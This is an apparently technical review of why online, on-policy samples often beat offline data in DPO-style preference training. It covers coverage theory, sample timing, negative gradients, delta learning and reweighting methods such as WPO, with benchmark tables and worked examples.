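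Researchers have suggested that new samples may help because they cover more of the possible responses, are better responses, or expose mistakes the model is currently likely to make. The benefit may also come from lowering the probability of rejected responses, which should matter most when the model would otherwise have written them.

### Measuring the gap

Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several of these explanations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. To stand in for human raters, they first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels in four public datasets, which covered Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and chatbot comparisons. They then used the model to relabel all the pairs.

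Offline runs trained the policy directly on the relabelled pairs. Online runs trained a smaller proxy preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label the policy's new samples. Both used the IPO loss and a 770-million-parameter policy, and the golden model evaluated the results.

The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that moves further has had more chance to improve. At the same KL divergence, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training. Its best result was also higher on all four datasets, even though the offline runs were tuned over learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting.

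The stored pairs were also fairly similar to the policy's own samples, because the SFT model had trained on both responses from every pair.

### Coverage

To test the coverage explanation, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run generated. Training a second policy on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model receives the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again. The shuffled set has the same responses and labels, so it should work about as well if coverage were the whole explanation.

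Training on shuffled online data gave little improvement over the original offline pairs, except on the chatbot comparisons, where it came close to online training. A little shuffling did no harm, but performance fell once the order was mixed enough. Samples from a slightly older policy therefore seem to be good enough, as they were in the 2025 mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues.

Coverage explained more of the gap when the policy was trained only to imitate the better response in each pair. With that loss, shuffled online data matched online training. With the IPO loss, the gap between shuffled data and online training shrank on two of three datasets as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters, so the evidence against coverage may be weaker for larger models.

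### The coverage coefficient

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) define coverage precisely in *The Importance of Online Data*. They compare offline DPO with what they call online RLHF, which is reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. They leave online DPO to future work.

Assume that the reference model wrote the training responses. For a policy π, the coverage coefficient is the largest value of

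π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

over all prompts and responses. A coefficient of 100 means that the policy writes some response 100 times as often as the reference model does. Errors about that response can therefore matter 100 times as much to the policy as they did in the training data.

Global coverage requires one limit, C_glo, that holds for every policy. Since a policy could put all its probability on the response least likely under the reference model, C_glo is 1 divided by that response's reference probability. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

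Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model rarely writes C and splits the remaining probability evenly between A and B. The table shows both coefficients. The local one covers policies within a KL divergence of 0.5.

| Reference probability of C | Global coefficient | Highest probability of C within the KL limit | Local coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.22 | 22 |
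| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.086 | 860 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 51,000 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0 | 1.9 |

Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the optimal policy, measured by the KL-penalized reward, is at most proportional to C_glo√ε, where C_glo is the global coverage coefficient. For online RLHF, the local coefficient replaces C_glo, so this guarantee requires only local coverage instead of the global coverage DPO needs.

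RLHF has the weaker requirement because its policy's KL divergence from the reference model is bounded. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, no policy can gain more than 2R in average reward over the reference model. The reference model has no KL penalty, so a policy that does at least as well on reward minus the penalty can't have a KL divergence above 2R/β.

DPO has no such limit. Suppose the reference model never writes C, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.1. With β at 0.1, this error multiplies both probabilities by e^(−1), or about 0.37. A falls to 0.29 and B to 0.07, which leaves 0.63 for C. The ratio of A to B is still correct, so the DPO loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. Xu and colleagues gave a similar counterexample that allowed arbitrarily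 large reward errors, but a small error is enough here.

Real language models don't fit the theorem's most extreme case, because they give every response some probability. But the global coefficient, C_glo, is still far too large to be useful. With only 100 possible tokens and ten-token responses, there are 10²⁰ responses, so C_glo is at least 10²⁰. DPO often works anyway, so this guarantee can't explain its successes.

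The guarantee for RLHF can also be loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL limit is 20. A policy that always writes a response the reference model writes once in a million draws has a KL divergence of 13.8, so it would stay within that limit. The theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for the learned reward.

### New samples without new labels

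If DPO's problem is the missing KL limit, new samples should help even without labels. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and uses unlabelled samples from the current policy to penalize its KL divergence. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 judged the outputs of two Pythia models, averaged over three runs:

| Model size | Training | Win rate | KL from reference |
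| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

Some of the benefit of online sampling therefore comes from controlling drift, which requires no new comparisons. The gain was less clear in general chat. HyPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0 to 30.7, while DPO raised it to 28.4. On MT-Bench, HyPO left the score about the same (8.09, compared with 8.10 before training), while DPO lowered it to 7.75. HyPO had a lower win rate than PPO on the Reddit summaries.

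### Responses outside the dataset

A model can also learn about responses that aren't in its training dataset, because its scores for different responses depend on the same parameters. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The model scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, and all three start with a probability of one third.

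Suppose the data compare only the second and third responses, and the second is better. A DPO step moves the weights along the difference between those two responses' features, which is (½, −½). A full step raises the first response's score by 0.5, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's by 0.5. Their probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

The chosen response has lost probability to one that never appeared in the data. If the true reward depends on the features in the same way, this likelihood displacement is harmless because the unseen response is the best. If it doesn't, the model may have moved towards a bad response. In 2025, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reported a related spillover between responses with similar meanings. For a neural network, coverage therefore depends on which responses are related as well as which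 ones appear in the data.

### Higher-quality responses

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training suffers because the stored responses are mediocre. They sampled two new responses to each prompt from policies that had finished 4,000 steps of online training, then labeled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the SFT model.

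They then varied the writers:

| Writer of one response | Writer of the other | Result of offline training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model (approximately) | SFT model (approximately) | Among the best |
| SFT model | Online policy at step 800 | Among the best |
| Online policy at step 800 | Online policy at step 4,000 | Poor |
| Online policy at step 4,000 | Online policy at step 4,000 | Poor |

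The first row is the original dataset, whose responses resemble the SFT model's. The useful datasets had at least one response close to what the SFT model would write. As the third row shows, a large difference in quality between the two responses wasn't enough. Quality, contrast and closeness to the SFT model can't vary fully independently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

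The RSO results suggest that better responses can still help if the starting model could have written them. RRHF also benefited from better responses, but it trains the model to imitate the best one directly. Experiments by Tang and colleagues show that a strong policy's responses can be poor material for contrastive training of a much weaker policy.

### The model's own likely errors

A mistake in ranking two responses matters little if the model will never write either of them. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, express this as a bound. For two responses y and y′, let

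δ(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) − β[Δ(y) − Δ(y′)]

The error δ is the true difference in reward between y and y′ minus the difference implied by the policy. The policy falls short of the optimum by at most the average of δ when y comes from the optimal policy and y′ comes from the current policy. Errors therefore add to this bound in proportion to how often these two policies produce the responses involved. New samples from the current policy supply y′, while RSO approximates drawing y from the optimal policy.

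Tang and colleagues found evidence that a policy's accuracy on stored pairs is a poor guide to how well it writes. They used each policy as a classifier by checking which response in a pair had the higher Δ. Offline policies chose correctly 60% to 70% of the time and online policies slightly less than 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy also correlated little with win rate.

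A policy trained online has less chance to learn to rank any fixed set of responses well, because its training pairs change as it improves. But each update is based on responses the policy currently writes, so even a small correction can affect its output.

### When on-policy samples mattered little

The benefit of new samples depends on how far the model has to move. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial rewards based on response length. They varied how many responses the policy generated before training on them, while keeping the size of each update fixed. With larger batches, later updates used older samples.

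| Task | Responses with the highest reward | Responses in the preference data | Benefit of newer samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum length | Much shorter than usual | Similar to the reference model's | Clear |
| Skewed length | Much shorter than usual | Mostly shortened, 5% ordinary SFT samples | Larger |
| Typical length | Near the dataset's average | Similar to the reference model's | Little or none |

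In the typical-length task, the reference model already tended to write responses of the right length, so the policy did not need to change much and the old samples stayed relevant. In the other two tasks, the policy had to move towards responses it rarely wrote, and new samples reflected that change.

A simpler experiment with ten-token responses and known rewards gave similar results. More frequent sampling helped whether the best responses were rare or common under the reference model, but using old samples did much less damage when the best responses were common. Since the rewards were known exactly, reward-model errors couldn't explain the difference.

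Tajwar and colleagues also found that newer samples improved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks. They argue that real preference tuning often resembles the minimum-length task in reverse, because labellers tend to prefer responses much longer than the SFT model usually writes.

Reusing samples wasn't always harmful. In the minimum-length task, PPO performed about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Training the model to imitate the best sample worked better with a second pass, but many more passes made it worse. PPO stops samples from contributing to the update once the policy has moved too far from them. Imitation lacks this limit, so repeated passes keep pulling the policy back towards its older behaviour.

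### The downward push on rejected responses

Fine-tuning on preferred responses directly raises only the probability of those responses. DPO and IPO also lower the probability of rejected responses, using what Tajwar and colleagues call a negative gradient. They compared these methods without drawing any new samples, to separate the effect of the negative gradient from the effect of on-policy data.

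DPO did much better than imitation on the minimum-length and skewed-length tasks but about the same on the typical-length task. It also produced larger gains than imitation on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. In the ten-token experiment, adding an explicit penalty on rejected responses closed most or all of the gap between best-of-N imitation and IPO. This is good evidence that the penalty itself helps, since the rest of the method stayed the same.

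The push and on-policy sampling also worked well together. Online DPO beat offline DPO, PPO and online imitation on the minimum-length and skewed-length tasks. On the typical-length task, all the methods did about equally well.

To explain the difference, the paper compares two ways of moving a policy p towards a target q. Offline imitation minimizes the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's responses. On-policy reinforcement learning minimizes a form of the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses. If each response has its own adjustable score, one step changes that score in proportion to

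q − p for the forward version

p × [log(q / p) + KL(p‖q)] for the reverse version

The bicycle summaries show how the two versions differ. The policy is still the SFT model, and the target is the later policy from that example.

| Summary | Current probability | Target probability | Forward change | Reverse change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (worst) | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
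| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.24 |
| D (best) | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.24 |

The reverse version most strongly lowers the probability of A, the worst summary and the one the policy writes most often. It raises the probability of D more slowly than the forward version does, because the policy rarely writes D. On-policy training can therefore correct common mistakes quickly but be slow to learn from rare good responses.

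The push caused likelihood displacement in one set-up but not in another. With the small Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the set-up used for Zephyr, it made the chosen responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model and to UltraFeedback's more distinct responses. The second explanation is consistent with the CHES results on similar pairs.

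The downward push can't explain the whole online advantage. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the better response, which has no explicit downward push, and still found a gap on most of their datasets.

### Choosing pairs that speed up training

Shi and colleagues studied how the choice of pairs affects the speed of DPO training. In their simplified setting, every response has its own adjustable score, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each update uses the exact average over all possible pairs.

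The DPO gradient for a pair depends on the difference between its true win rate and the win rate implied by the policy. Near the solution, this difference is about σ′(z) × δ, where z is the true difference in reward, δ is the policy's error in z, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function σ. The slope is 0.25 when two responses are equally good and about 0.20 when their rewards differ by 1, so the same error gets a weaker correction when the responses differ more in quality.

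Sampling all pairs equally leaves this imbalance in place, so each update removes only a fraction of the error. This is called linear convergence. The researchers' solution is to sample pairs in proportion to 1/σ′(z), which equals

2 + e^z + e^(−z)

The 2 corresponds to pairs drawn uniformly, and the other terms to pairs in which one response comes from a distribution favouring high rewards and the other from one favouring low rewards. With this mixture and the right learning rate, each update cancels the main part of the error and leaves a remainder proportional to the square of the error, which is known as quadratic convergence.

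The true rewards are unknown in practice, so a second version uses the policy's implicit rewards. The table gives the proven upper limits on the remaining error.

| Updates | Uniform pairs | Mixture using true rewards | Mixture using implicit rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Language-model training can't achieve such rates, because it estimates gradients from a limited number of samples. When the gradient has small random errors, the proofs show only that the mixtures reach an error proportional to the noise. The proofs also don't cover models whose responses share parameters.

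Their practical sampler mixes two kinds of pairs, in a ratio that depends on an assumed range of rewards. Some pairs are two ordinary samples from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates the policy's changes since the reference model, and the other from a distribution halfway back to the reference model. With the current and later policies from the bicycle example, the exaggerated distribution would produce D 69% of the time and the halfway one 27%.

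Shi and colleagues compared four sources of pairs over three rounds of DPO, using the same reward model to label all of them. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts from two datasets, averaged over three runs.

| Source of pairs | SafeRLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
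| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| New sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Sampling from the current policy instead of the reference model added about 5 points on both datasets. The new sampler added another 2.4 points on SafeRLHF, but its 0.9-point lead on the other dataset is within the variation between runs. The reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the results, and the evaluation didn't include public benchmarks.

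### Where theory and experiments disagree

The bound on the policy's shortfall explains the 5-point gain from newer samples better than the convergence theory does, because the bound gives more weight to errors on responses that the current policy generates. The convergence theory treats sampling from the reference model and sampling from the current policy as versions of uniform sampling, with the same linear rate, so it doesn't predict the gain.

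The shuffling experiment is a problem for any explanation based only on the final optimum. Shuffling doesn't change which policy has the lowest average loss on a dataset, yet it changed the policy that training produced. The order of the pairs must therefore affect the path of training, which the coverage theorem doesn't describe.

Tang and colleagues point to another conflict in their experiment with high-quality pairs. Offline IPO should in theory find the policy with the best trade-off between its win rate against the policy that generated the data and its KL divergence from the SFT model, but training barely improved the win rate as the KL divergence grew. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data include every possible response, while a strong policy's samples cover only a small part of them.

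Their trained policies were also far from the theoretical optimum in ranking their own samples. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, an optimal policy's implicit rewards should rank its own samples correctly. None of the trained policies, including the online ones, did this significantly better than chance.

Better labels may explain part of the online advantage, but they can't explain all of it. The proxy preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) found that two-stage RLHF can learn more efficiently than DPO from limited data. But the gap remained with both the shuffled pairs, which the proxy model labeled, and the high-quality pairs, which the golden model labeled.

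These experiments most strongly support the timing of the samples as the explanation, particularly when the policy has to move far from its starting point. Lanchantin and colleagues' controlled chat runs from 2025 also support it. But refreshing the samples also changes coverage and response quality, so those runs separate the explanations less well than the shuffling experiment does.

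## When responses from other models work as well or better

Ranking a model's own samples can only promote responses the model already writes. If it gives a good answer to a prompt once in 1,000 tries, eight samples will include a good answer less than 1% of the time, and 64 samples about 6% of the time. When none of the samples is good, the labeller still picks a winner, so the model learns to prefer one poor answer to another. A person or a stronger model could supply a good answer.

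Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state this limit as a theorem, in which a DPO step does not change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. Taken literally, this is too strong, because probabilities have to sum to 1. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, training on A and B alone also changed the probability of C. It is safer to say that the loss has no term that raises the probability of a missing response, so any change in that probability is a side effect.

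### The same pairs for different starting models

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested how much the choice between on-policy and off-policy data depends on the starting model. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO, using either off-policy or on-policy pairs in each round. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, labelled both kinds of pairs, and the prompts and loss also stayed the same.

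Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been trained on human preferences. The other two, Zephyr's SFT model and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, had received only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr SFT | Phi-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
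| On-policy | None | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

In the first round, on-policy pairs gave Llama three times the gain that off-policy pairs did, but they gave Zephyr less than half the gain. Zephyr did best when it trained on other models' responses first and its own second. Reversing that order lowered its score by 11 points.

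The Phi-2 results are much weaker evidence. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, and most of the differences in that column are about that size. The same problem affects a later test on Pythia 6.9B, which never scored above 3%. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave a somewhat clearer result. Its score rose from 5.41% to 9.27% after two off-policy rounds, but only to 5.75% after two on-policy rounds.

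### Two proposed stages of training

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model has little information about what the labeller prefers and benefits from diverse responses. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it can already write fairly good responses and benefits from high-quality ones. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second after a round on UltraFeedback.

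A third dataset for Zephyr was made to separate these properties from the question of which model wrote the responses. Both responses in each pair were sampled from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the pairs are off-policy for Zephyr but less diverse than UltraFeedback's, which several models wrote. Llama's responses are also better, with GPT-4 Turbo preferring them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses about 59% of the time after adjusting for length.

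| Pairs | Zephyr's gain in round one | Gain in round two, after UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Sampled from Llama | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Sampled from Zephyr | 5.58 | 12.51 |

In the first round, Llama's responses helped Zephyr no more than Zephyr's own did, so neither higher quality nor simply being off-policy explains why UltraFeedback was so useful. Diversity is a reasonable guess, but Sun and colleagues measure it by the difference between the log-probabilities of a pair's two responses, which can be large just because one response is longer.

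The second round gives some support to on-policy sampling. Zephyr's own samples improved it by 4 points more than Llama's samples did. Zephyr's win rate at that point was still lower than Llama's (20.77% vs. 24.59%), so higher sample quality is unlikely to explain the larger gain.

### A test for choosing the source

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, a labeller compares each of two responses from the current policy with each of two from the off-policy dataset. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the policy should be trained on its own samples, and otherwise on the dataset. With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of DPO.

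The derivation assumes that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's. Each source's implied ranking therefore always puts its own responses first, so the share of comparisons it wins measures how often its ranking agrees with the labeller's.

Before training, Llama's responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, and these shares correctly predicted the better source for each model in the first round. After a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and on-policy pairs became the better choice, as the test predicted. The test failed when Zephyr's first round used its own samples instead. Its share was then 58%, but a second round on UltraFeedback gave a gain of 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for another round on its own samples.

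Sun and colleagues attribute this failure to the low quality of Zephyr's samples, which won only 46% of comparisons with UltraFeedback when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. PairRM had ranked Zephyr's samples higher. The test's result therefore depends heavily on the labeller, and the test never measures diversity, the property that is supposed to define the first stage. In practice it selects the source with the better responses. RRHF's results fit that simpler rule, since Alpaca's own replies helped when they were better than the dataset's.

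Repeating the experiment with the SLiC-HF loss gave a broadly similar pattern, except for an unexplained drop in Llama's win rate. It fell to 12.66% when Llama trained on off-policy pairs first and on-policy pairs second, the order that had worked very well for Zephyr under DPO.

### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues look at the two responses in a pair separately. Suppose the chosen response comes from a distribution π_w and the rejected response, independently, from π_l. For any two responses a and b, the data show a beating b in proportion to π_w(a) × π_l(b), and b beating a in proportion to π_w(b) × π_l(a). The ideal DPO policy has to match these odds, which makes its probability for each response proportional to

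π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

The formula requires the two responses to be independent, which they aren't when a labeller picks the better of two samples. It doesn't require people's preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the formula reduces to π_w, so DPO only learns to imitate the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that it would be unreasonable to expect much better responses after training. But they also note that practitioners often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, where the formula allows the policy to produce better responses than the chosen ones. In the bicycle example, suppose the rejected summaries come from the SFT model and the chosen ones from the later policy, which writes D half the time. The ideal policy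 also writes D half the time at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it writes D more than 99.99% of the time, so its average summary is better than the average chosen one.

The experiments used five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, which a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked from best to worst. The Tülu 3 8B SFT model was then trained with DPO on different combinations of these responses. IFEval measures instruction following, GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and every figure is an average of three runs.

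| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 |

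Changing the chosen response moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 11 points, compared with 3 for the rejected response. AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval scores both fell steadily as the rejected responses got better, so their quality probably has a small effect, although Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend.

When the gap in quality is larger, the chosen response is usually better too, so they also varied the two separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2, but widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only about 1 point.

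They also analysed a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes every rejected response. When β is small, this is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Lowering the log-probabilities of random samples from the policy, all with equal weight, has no effect on average, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. The two methods also scored similarly in their experiment. On AlpacaEval 2, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 and fine-tuning scored 35.8, and the differences on the other benchmarks were even smaller.

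The result applies only when nobody ranks the new samples. In ordinary online DPO, a labeller marks the worse of two samples as rejected, so the downward pushes fall mainly on bad responses and don't cancel out.

### Learning from two weaker models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives a very different account, in which the model learns from the difference, or delta, between the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response doesn't have to be better than what the model already writes.

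In the clearest example, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response, and Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Headings afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards the three headings in its training data. DPO trained it to favor more headings, and it went on to make nearly every word a heading. The model went far beyond its training data, but the pairs didn't show how many headings were too many.

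For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented model family. They report that the original data came from strong models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, responding to 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses, and each pair combined the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but took every chosen response from a small model and every rejected response from an even smaller model in the same family. They always treated the larger model's response as better, so no labeller compared the two. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

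| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B SFT | Average of the chosen model itself | Average after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No DPO | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best of the weak datasets matched the original. For training OLMo 2 7B, it also matched OLMo 2's preference data (55.0 against 54.8), which was made in nearly the same way as Tülu 3's.

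Some of the weak models are stronger on particular tasks than their averages suggest. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the Tülu SFT model scored 31.2. But Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly lower than the Tülu model on GSM8K (75.7 against 76.0), and training with its responses still raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5.

The labels don't seem to explain this either. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead of the rule's gave an average of 62.9.

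Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped up to roughly the student's own level but made little difference beyond it.

Two pairings made the student worse: 72B responses preferred over 32B responses, and 72B over 14B. Both the preferred and rejected responses lost probability during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of responses much better than the student's own is especially harmful.

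### How a difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, where a model is a list of numbers and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that list and the correct one. Suppose the correct list is (1, 0, 0), where the first number represents real skill and the other two represent separate kinds of error.

| Model | Skill | Error 1 | Error 2 | Accuracy |
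| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 80% |
| Better teacher | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 70% |
| Worse teacher | 0.28 | 0 | 0.96 | 59% |
| Better teacher minus worse | 0.32 | 0 | −0.16 | – |
| Student after adding the difference | 1.12 | 0.60 | −0.16 | 84% |

Copying the better teacher completely would lower the student to 70%. Subtracting one teacher from the other removes most of the error they share, so the difference is mostly skill, and adding it raises the student to 84%.

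The method fails if the difference also amplifies the student's existing errors enough to outweigh the gain in skill. The proof relies on unrelated errors rarely aligning when a model has very many parameters. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, so this condition is less likely to hold for them. The proof also requires training to stop before the student picks up too much of the difference in the teachers' errors.

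### Reweighting other models' pairs

In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) try to make training on a fixed set of other models' responses resemble on-policy training. If we drew pairs from the current policy and kept only those in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) therefore multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response, and recalculates the weights as the policy changes.

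Whole-response probabilities are too extreme to use directly, so WPO uses the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. It also divides each token's probability by the expected probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. This keeps a response from looking off-policy just because the prompt allows many different answers.

For example, take two pairs of 20-token responses, with the expected token probability constant within each pair:

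| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean token probability, chosen | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mean token probability, rejected | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Expected probability of a sampled token | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Final weight | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| DPO loss at the first step | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| WPO loss at the first step | 0.69 | 0.23 |

DPO weights the two pairs equally at the first step, while WPO gives the first pair three times the weight of the second. If WPO used whole-response probabilities, the first pair's weight would be about 24 trillion times the second's. If the second prompt were more open-ended, with an expected token probability of 0.35, the second pair's weight would rise to 0.98, almost equal to the first's.

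With UltraFeedback pairs, Zephyr's SFT model had a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 24.4 after WPO and 20.6 after DPO, while Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 33.8 and 28.2, all averaged over five runs. Average MT-Bench scores differed by less than the variation between runs, but when a judge compared the answers directly, WPO's win rate against DPO was 60% for Zephyr and 58% for Llama.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO's weights are not a correct statistical adjustment. A proper correction divides the policy's probability of writing a response by that of the model that wrote it, which WPO leaves out. If the policy is equally likely to write two responses but the original model was ten times as likely to write the first, the first should get a tenth of the second's weight. In the paper's own experiments, WPO still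 consistently improved on DPO.

Reweighting also doesn't change the form of the loss. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a study of preference training for speech models, notes that WPO keeps DPO's relative margin, so likelihood displacement is still possible. Reweighting can't add responses that the dataset lacks, either.

### Mixed datasets

In the WPO experiments, adding some of the model's own responses helped far more than reweighting. Plain DPO on a hybrid dataset of on-policy and off-policy responses scored 37.9 starting from Zephyr's SFT model and 44.2 starting from Llama, gains of 17 and 16 points over DPO on UltraFeedback alone. WPO on the hybrid data reached 42.0 and 45.8. Zhou and colleagues report that hybrid data worked better than either source alone, and that using on-policy data mattered more for rejected responses than for chosen ones.

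Pan and colleagues found something similar with much smaller amounts. They mixed rejected responses from the model itself into UltraFeedback data, at 10% or 20% of the total.

| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High quality | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
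| Low quality | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Low quality | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Low quality | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

When the chosen responses were good, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 5 points, and doubling the share raised it no further. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by about 2 points. When the chosen responses were poor, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by less than 2 points.

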